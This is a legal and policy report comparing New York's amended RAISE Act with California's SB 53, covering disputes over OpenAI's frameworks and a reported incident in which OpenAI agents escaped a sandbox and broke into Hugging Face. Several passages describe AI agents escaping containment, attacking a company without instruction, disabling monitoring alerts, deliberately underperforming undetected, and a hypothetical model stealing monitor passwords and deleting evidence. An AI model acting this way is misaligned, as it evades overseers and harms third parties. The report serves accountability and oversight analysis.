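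S 8828 dropped the cost tests and the distillation rule, and adopted California's two tiers, divided at $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory that has spent $300 million on training but has little revenue would have had every duty under the original act, but now falls into the lower tier and does not have to publish a framework. The amended act fully covers a company with revenue above $500 million that trains a frontier model for less than $100 million, which the original act did not cover. The revenue test has some advantage, because a cost test would exempt more models as computing gets cheaper. But a distilled model is now exempt unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, even if it can do nearly everything the larger model can.

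The original act also required developers to report many more incidents than the amended act does. It covered the theft or accidental release of model weights, critical failures of safety controls, unauthorised use of a model, and a model acting without a user's request. Developers had to report these events if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended act keeps New York's short reporting deadline but copies California's narrower list, under which a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

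The amendments cut maximum penalties by 90 percent. The Attorney General can now seek up to $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million, and up to $3 million for later ones, down from $30 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum for a repeat violation dropped from about 6 percent of annual revenue to about 0.6 percent. The original act also let the Attorney General ask a court to order a company to stop a violation. The amended act provides only for civil penalties, although it preserves remedies under other laws.

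The amendments also removed two provisions. The first would have let state officials demand a developer's safety protocol with no redactions except those required by federal law. The second would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

S 8828 also made parts of the law stricter. It lowered the casualty threshold for mass harm from at least 100 to more than 50, though the harm must now come from a single incident. It specified ten subjects that a framework must cover, and required a public report with each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It extended the law to frontier developers that spend too little on computing to have been covered by the original act, but gave them only the lighter duties.

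### Lobbying and the sponsors' defence

In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had a point. The original act did not define an unreasonable risk or an appropriate safeguard, so a company might not have known whether a release was legal until a court decided. The amendment resolved this by deleting the safety standard, although it could have made the standard more precise instead.

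Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that the tech industry had lobbied against the bill before Hochul proposed her changes, but does not link individual companies to particular cuts. Berman and Oberfield write that the governor insisted on the amendments in vigorous negotiations and that the changes "dampened considerably" the bill's reach. As with the late changes to SB 53, the sequence suggests that industry pressure mattered but does not establish how much.

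The two sponsors still defended the deal. In the governor's press release, published by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, State Senator Andrew Gounardes called it "an enormous win". Assemblymember Alex Bores claimed that New York now had the country's strongest AI transparency law, and that supporters had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Compared with California's law, Bores's claim about transparency is fair on incident deadlines and the powers of the state office, but not on protection for employees. Neither sponsor mentions the dropped ban in the release.

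In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill to restore part of what the amendment had removed. It would require the new state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows the bill in a Senate committee, with no action after the day it was introduced.

### What New York adds to California's rules

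The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can therefore largely write one set of public documents for both states. The laws differ mostly in what a company must tell the government, how quickly it must do so, and what the government can then demand.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as amended |
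|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief |
| Office that receives them | OES | DIGIT, an office within DFS |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office accepts |
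| Power to add reporting duties | Legislature only | The office, by regulation |
| Registration | None | At least every two years, with details of owners |
| Source of funding | State budget | Fees on large frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No |

The 72-hour deadline was already in the original act. The period starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reads California's rule as covering only incidents that a company definitely knows about. On that reading, New York's deadline differs from California's in when the period starts as well as in its length.

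Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), dropped the reasonable-belief test and described a deadline that ran only from the company's own determination. A developer could then have delayed the deadline by delaying its decision. S 8828 kept the test, using the original act's stricter wording. According to Skadden, the memo also provided that developers could describe the limits of what they knew about incidents involving models that unrelated companies had modified. S 8828 has no such provision, but it doesn't stop a developer from explaining those limits in a report.

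An office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers in New York, administers the act and can issue regulations to implement it. The office may also consider new reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as requiring developers to provide follow-up information after an incident or send their frameworks directly to the office. California's legislature would have to pass another law to add such requirements. New York's act authorises more disclosure but does not clearly let DFS decide how safe a model must be, which explains why Gounardes wanted a separate bill on minimum standards.

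Large frontier developers must register by filing a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law on registration, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless their statement is current and they have paid their fees. This is the only release ban left in the act, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

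The statement must give the company's names, addresses and contact people. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer need only list owners of at least 50 percent, and often there will be none, so a developer that goes public will usually disclose less about its owners to DFS. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

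The office will publish a list of the companies that have registered. California has no such list, so outsiders can only estimate which companies its law covers. A company that wrongly decides it is exempt won't appear on New York's list, but its rivals, journalists and the state will be able to see that it is missing.

After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not registering or for submitting false information, without going to court. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of any company that must register. The Attorney General might also be able to seek the larger penalties, because they apply to any failure to send a document the act requires. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

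DFS funds the office through fees, dividing the full cost of administering the act among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. The office does not have to compete for money in the state budget, but because only a handful of companies share the cost, each has a strong interest in keeping the office small.

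Like California, New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but New York requires them to send the office a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. The office can share incident reports and summaries of internal risk with other government bodies, including the Attorney General. As in California, the public cannot obtain these documents through records requests. The office must publish its first annual report in January 2028, a year after California's first is due.

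### No whistleblower section

The amended act has no counterpart to SB 53's protections for employees. A March 2025 print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a section on employees' protections and rights and referred to audit reports, but lawmakers, not Hochul, removed both before the vote in June.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees in every industry from retaliation. It covers people who tell a supervisor or a public body about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects former employees and many independent contractors, so in some ways it is broader than SB 53, which limits its special protection to employees with safety duties. But New York does not require AI developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel or to keep the people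 who use it informed. An employee who works only in California would normally have to rely on California's law.

### Models with a connection to New York

The act covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. Where a company is headquartered does not alone determine whether the act applies, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out. A San Francisco developer that offers its model to customers in Manhattan deploys it partly in New York and must comply. In practice, the act will reach almost every frontier model sold across the United States.

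It is harder to tell whether the act covers models that a company uses only internally. If a developer trains a model in Texas and lets only its staff in California use it, New York's law does not apply, so the state receives no summary of the risks and no report if something goes wrong. If an employee in New York starts using the same model remotely, the model is arguably operating partly in the state. But the act does not define "operating", and a company could argue that the model operates where its servers are. The territorial limit therefore matters most for unreleased models, about which the public knows least. The act also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium, and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

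### One incident, two clocks

Alder, the invented company, has $4 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It uses the model for software work in its San Francisco and New York offices. On Monday, 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity logs.

By 10 a.m. on Wednesday, 3 March, the security team has recovered the missing entries. They show that the model copied passwords for the system that monitors it and then deleted the evidence. Nobody had been testing it for deception. The team believes that the model could use the same method to escape the company's control, with catastrophic results. Alder now has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, which starts New York's 72-hour period. It ends at 10 a.m. on Saturday, 6 March, because the act makes no exception for weekends.

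Alder's risk committee meets at 3 p.m. on Monday, 8 March, and formally concludes that the event qualifies. If California's 15 days start with that conclusion, as Skadden's reading suggests, the report to OES is due on 23 March. If the security team's findings on 3 March counted as discovery, the report is due on 18 March. A cautious company would use the earlier date, which is still 12 days after New York's deadline.

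If Alder reports to both states on 10 March, it meets California's deadline on either reading but is four days late in New York, where the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Under the wording in Hochul's memo, the report would be on time, because the 72 hours would run from the committee's decision until 11 March.

Now suppose the team discovers at 2 p.m. on Thursday, 4 March, that the model has used one of the passwords to change the chemical controls at a client's water plant, and that people could soon die. Both states' laws give Alder 24 hours, until 2 p.m. on Friday, to alert the police or another suitable authority. Alder must still file the separate report with New York by Saturday morning, and can amend it later.

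If the same thing happened at Birch, the invented developer with $90 million in revenue, the same deadlines would apply, but neither statute sets a civil penalty if Birch misses them.

### Preparing for 1 January 2027

The act calls for an office within DFS but does not name it. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (January 2026) reported that Hochul would propose an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to oversee several of the state's AI laws. DIGIT now administers the RAISE Act.

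On 21 September, Hochul announced Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act and DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DFS staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more people in the following weeks and months. The announcement came little more than three months before DIGIT had to be ready to receive reports of dangerous incidents within 72 hours.

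The registration portal opened on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and large frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January. DFS has also issued guidance on the summaries of internal risk, which are due within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement.

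On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, a state university, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (Diario Libre, 2026) reported that the centre would bring together 80 experts and use Empire AI's computing power. Its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. The Paypers put its initial backing at $55 million in donations and capital. The centre could help the state recognise a weak framework, but the act does not require developers to let the centre test unreleased models or to improve frameworks it finds weak.

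At the September announcement, Hochul was considering going further by requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms, similar to those in SB 1047, that could isolate or turn off an advanced model if it went out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

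## OpenAI's missing risk tiers: must a developer follow its own framework?

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer choose its own safety rules but requires it to follow them. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating this requirement. OpenAI denies it. The main question is how firmly OpenAI committed itself in documents that it wrote and can revise.

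### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they need. The policy called for models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

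OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had written in the system card published with GPT-5.3-Codex that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in the model, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests.

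The Midas Project doubted that proxy tests could settle the matter, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay that presents the Midas Project's case, that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view. Gallagher adds that OpenAI conceded in the system card that its safeguards might not appear to meet the policy's standard.

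The timing weakens OpenAI's position. OpenAI could have amended the policy and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it presented its reading as a clarification and issued it with the model whose release depended on it. If a developer could settle every unclear rule in its own favour on release day, the duty to comply would barely constrain it. In OpenAI's defence, it disclosed its reading, and a court might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule with two plausible meanings. SB 53's good-faith exception would not help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework.

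The February allegation also assumed that SB 53 bound OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework. In Nolan's account, OpenAI disputed what the policy meant, but not that the law applied to it. Less than four months later, the company designated a different document as its framework under SB 53.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is identified in its text as the frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires. It is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI continues to use its Preparedness Framework alongside it, which covers, among other things, practices that go beyond legal requirements.

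OpenAI assesses four categories of risk under the new framework: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation includes election interference and other campaigns to distort public opinion. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Only manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI presumably included it because the framework also serves the European code.

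For three of the categories, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability:

| Tier | Cyber offence | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help that people could find publicly, or material help with known methods of attack | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
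| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks; reliably evades detection, including by people or systems reading its reasoning |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

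OpenAI sets no risk tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. It also calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI systems that improve themselves.

OpenAI's framework commits the company to less than Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Forlini describes a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each of the four categories, with particular mitigations for each tier. The framework has no tiers for manipulation, and it does not tie any specific safeguard to a tier. OpenAI uses tiers to estimate risk only "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promises to publish the tier a model has reached.

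Some of its other commitments are firmer. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI undertakes to:

- run evaluations before release that indicate whether the model may have reached a new tier;
- review the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk;
- withhold the model if the risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce it enough;
- write down why it considers the risk acceptable, and what could make that judgement wrong;
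- record the results in a transparency report, and publish details in the system card or elsewhere at launch.

OpenAI does not define an acceptable level of risk. An outsider could show that the company had skipped an evaluation, but would struggle to show that it had released a model too dangerous under its own rules.

### Three releases without a tier

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. It cited three releases since the framework's publication: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Forlini found no risk tier in any of their system cards. OpenAI had instead assessed the models against the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this could not replace the missing tiers because the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

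In the overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework but gives no tier from the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI revised the card several times in September, correcting health results, rewriting parts of the alignment section, and adding appendices on two related models and a new kind of agent. The change log through 29 September records no added tiers.

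For cybersecurity, OpenAI leaves out little except the tier label. It says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That description is very close to the framework's Tier 3 for cyber offence, so a reader with both documents can match them.

A reader can't do the same for loss of control, although OpenAI publishes relevant evidence in the Astra card. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that OpenAI had requested. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, Astra had more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and was less likely to include incriminating information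 there. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

Under the framework, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. Astra went undetected in one kind of test but only sometimes in another, so the published evidence fits either Tier 1 or Tier 2. OpenAI's judgement would have been informative, particularly because two months earlier its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

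OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the tiers are missing.

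### Publishing, implementing and complying

OpenAI published a framework on 28 May. For almost five months before that, it needed another document that met SB 53's requirements, and both sides in the February dispute argued as though the Preparedness Framework was that document.

Implementation is harder to judge from outside, because OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without including them in a system card. But its transparency reports must also summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the framework, the public should be able to read a summary of its conclusions. If it did not, the framework's statement that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control would be hard to defend. This is the Midas Project's best argument, and it does not depend on OpenAI's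 use of the word "tier".

OpenAI could answer that the statute asks for a summary but does not prescribe its form. On that view, the alignment and monitoring results in the Astra card are the summary, and the law does not require a number from one to three. The company could also rely on the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". That argument is weak for cyber offence, because OpenAI's Critical rating shows that an assessment was practicable. It is stronger for loss of control, where OpenAI had warned that most of the tiers were exploratory. Even so, a court would probably want to know why a tier was inappropriate or impracticable for Astra, and OpenAI has not given a reason in its public replies.

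The appeal to the Preparedness Framework is weaker. OpenAI chose the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so following another policy shows compliance only where the two overlap. If the Midas Project is right that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, they do not overlap on the risk in dispute. OpenAI could point out that, according to the newer framework, the two documents "together" describe its practices. But if the Preparedness Framework counts as part of how OpenAI complies, its promises, including the one at issue in February, look more like legal obligations.

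The accusation is weakest on manipulation, because OpenAI never created tiers for it and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. OpenAI also never expressly promised to publish tiers for any risk. The charge that it has not published a proper assessment of loss of control is more serious, and OpenAI has not answered it. The financial stakes are small in either case. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, for a company that Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion.

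### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones before OpenAI did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached certain capabilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the older policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations for them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the central commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

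SB 53 would not have prevented that change even if Anthropic had designated the older policy as its framework, because a company is free to weaken its own framework. The choice of document still mattered, because SB 53 would have required Anthropic to keep a detailed promise in the Frontier Compliance Framework until the company changed it, but did not require it to keep the same promise in the voluntary policy.

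Google's dispute is about when it must test again. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

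A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model, so the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The inference is plausible, but the timing does not prove it. It is also uncertain whether SB 53 covered Google then, because in January the Institute for Law & AI could not identify Google as a frontier developer from public information.

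xAI had written the most precise rule of the three. Under the risk management framework it published in August 2025, it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act as agents, as coding models often do. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI could not have violated it. But the case shows the value of a number, because anyone could compare 71.9 with 50. Nobody can make a similar comparison with OpenAI's "acceptable levels" of risk.

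Gallagher does not discuss Meta's framework.

### The incentive to promise little

SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a developer can lower its risk of violating its own framework by committing to less. Commercial competition also discourages strict commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it might have had to slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had actually led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

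Both men were talking about a voluntary policy. Making such a policy legally binding gives a developer another reason to write it cautiously. Gallagher's conclusion that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules" goes further than the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the state a separate document and left many of their detailed commitments elsewhere, which fits that incentive. But a penalty of at most $1 million is too small to explain much of a large developer's behaviour. Both companies still publish their voluntary policies, and Anthropic weakened its own for competitive reasons that would have existed without SB 53.

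Gallagher thinks someone other than the developers should write the standards. A private board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to American companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Gallagher argues that independent audits alone would not be enough, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own compliance framework would probably find that it had complied.

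Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best ones. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement the law. The study also defends letting developers design their own practices, as the governor's expert report had, but it treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California must make early. SB 53 does not clearly give any state office the power to dictate that level of detail.

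The better defence of SB 53 is that outsiders can now compare what a company promised with what it did, and the state can penalise the company if the two differ. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its safety policy risked mainly embarrassment. Even Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard, could base a legal accusation on it. *Fortune* reported his group's September analysis, which relied on documents OpenAI had published, 11 days after Astra's release. A vague framework also hurts its developer, because critics can compare it with a competitor's and point out what it lacks.

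Researchers have begun to make such comparisons more systematically. SaferAI, a nonprofit, evaluated companies' safety frameworks in 2025, in a study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Grading the documents can reveal which companies promise little, but it can't show whether companies keep their promises. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to frameworks. SB 53 requires developers to announce only material changes, so small edits could gradually weaken a framework without notice. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

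### No case under SB 53

Publicly comparing a developer's conduct with its framework leads to penalties under SB 53 only if California's Attorney General acts on the comparison. In February, his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December, it had announced no SB 53 case over either of the Midas Project's allegations.

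The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He based the suit on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. Neither report mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to follow its framework.

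## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It was running them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI initially said they were looking for the answers to the test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*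 (2026) puts the number at about 700.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In an update to that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were helping to produce an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. In its August technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

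### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to OES. If OpenAI discovered the attack no later than 21 July, a report would have been due by 5 August. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded within days of OpenAI's disclosure that the law arguably did not require a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated the same conclusion without the "arguably". Whether the law required a report depends on whether the attack fits any of the statute's four categories of incident.

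Loss of control is the most natural description of the attack, because OpenAI's agents left the environment meant to contain them and did something the company had not asked for. But a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no public account of the attack mentions either. OpenAI would have had to report the same behaviour if the agents had disabled a service that a hospital relied on and this had injured a patient.

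The category for model weights has the same condition, so it does not apply either. No public account describes the agents copying the weights of a frontier model. The state alleges that in another incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Even if they had copied weights there, OpenAI would have had to report it only if someone was hurt.

The category for a catastrophic risk that materialises is harder to rule out, because property damage can be enough. The attack matches two of the causes on the statute's list, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But Arnold and Llerena read the category as requiring more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and they describe the financial harm from the attack as limited.

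A lawyer for the state could reply that this category mentions only "harm", without repeating the minimum. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. The argument is still a stretch, because a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm on a very large scale, and it would be odd to conclude that one had materialised when the damage was small.

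That leaves deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, which requires no harm but has several conditions of its own.

An AI agent can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to the Associated Press, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", but that passage describes the models in general. To meet the definition, the state would need evidence of concealment in this attack.

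The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. As Arnold and Llerena point out, nothing suggests that the test was meant to produce an attack on a real company.

They consider the condition on increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and that a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*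 (2026). If OpenAI learned that from the attack, the attack demonstrated more than a routine gain in ability.

A report was therefore arguably due, but OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that the attack did not qualify. Arnold and Llerena object to the rule's design for this reason. A developer may need a full investigation to find out whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased, but reports are meant to inform the state early.

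A different event may fit the deception category better. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report this would depend partly on whether the behaviour arose in a test designed to produce it.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that before the late amendments to SB 53, the incident categories for stolen weights and loss of control did not require death or injury. Under that wording, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. New York's law and Illinois's similar SB 315 use the same incident definition as the enacted California law. New York's 72-hour deadline would therefore not apply to an attack outside that definition, although DIGIT may be able to ask for more by regulation.

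### What confidentiality hides

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with OES. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack. KQED does not name the agencies. A public records request cannot settle the question because SB 53 exempts incident reports from such requests.

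The first annual report from OES, due from January 2027, may not show whether OpenAI reported the attack, because OES will anonymise and aggregate the information. A total of zero for 2026 would almost certainly mean that OpenAI did not report it, but if the total is one or more, readers will not be able to tell which company reported what. OpenAI's summaries of internal risk, which might also mention the attack, are confidential too.

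KQED contrasts this secrecy with California's data breach rules, which require a company to disclose when hackers steal people's data from it. A company whose AI hacks others has no comparable duty to disclose that publicly.

Even if OpenAI did file a report, OES may not have learned much from the few details that the law requires. Arnold and Llerena list what a government would need to know to judge the danger, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether earlier incidents had given warning. They would also want to know how long OpenAI took to notice the attack and when it planned to resume testing. SB 53 gives OES no express power to demand these answers, but the Attorney General could demand them under his general investigative powers.

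### The investigation and the figure of 80

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He subpoenaed OpenAI late that month, by which time the investigation also covered other incidents. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November, Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

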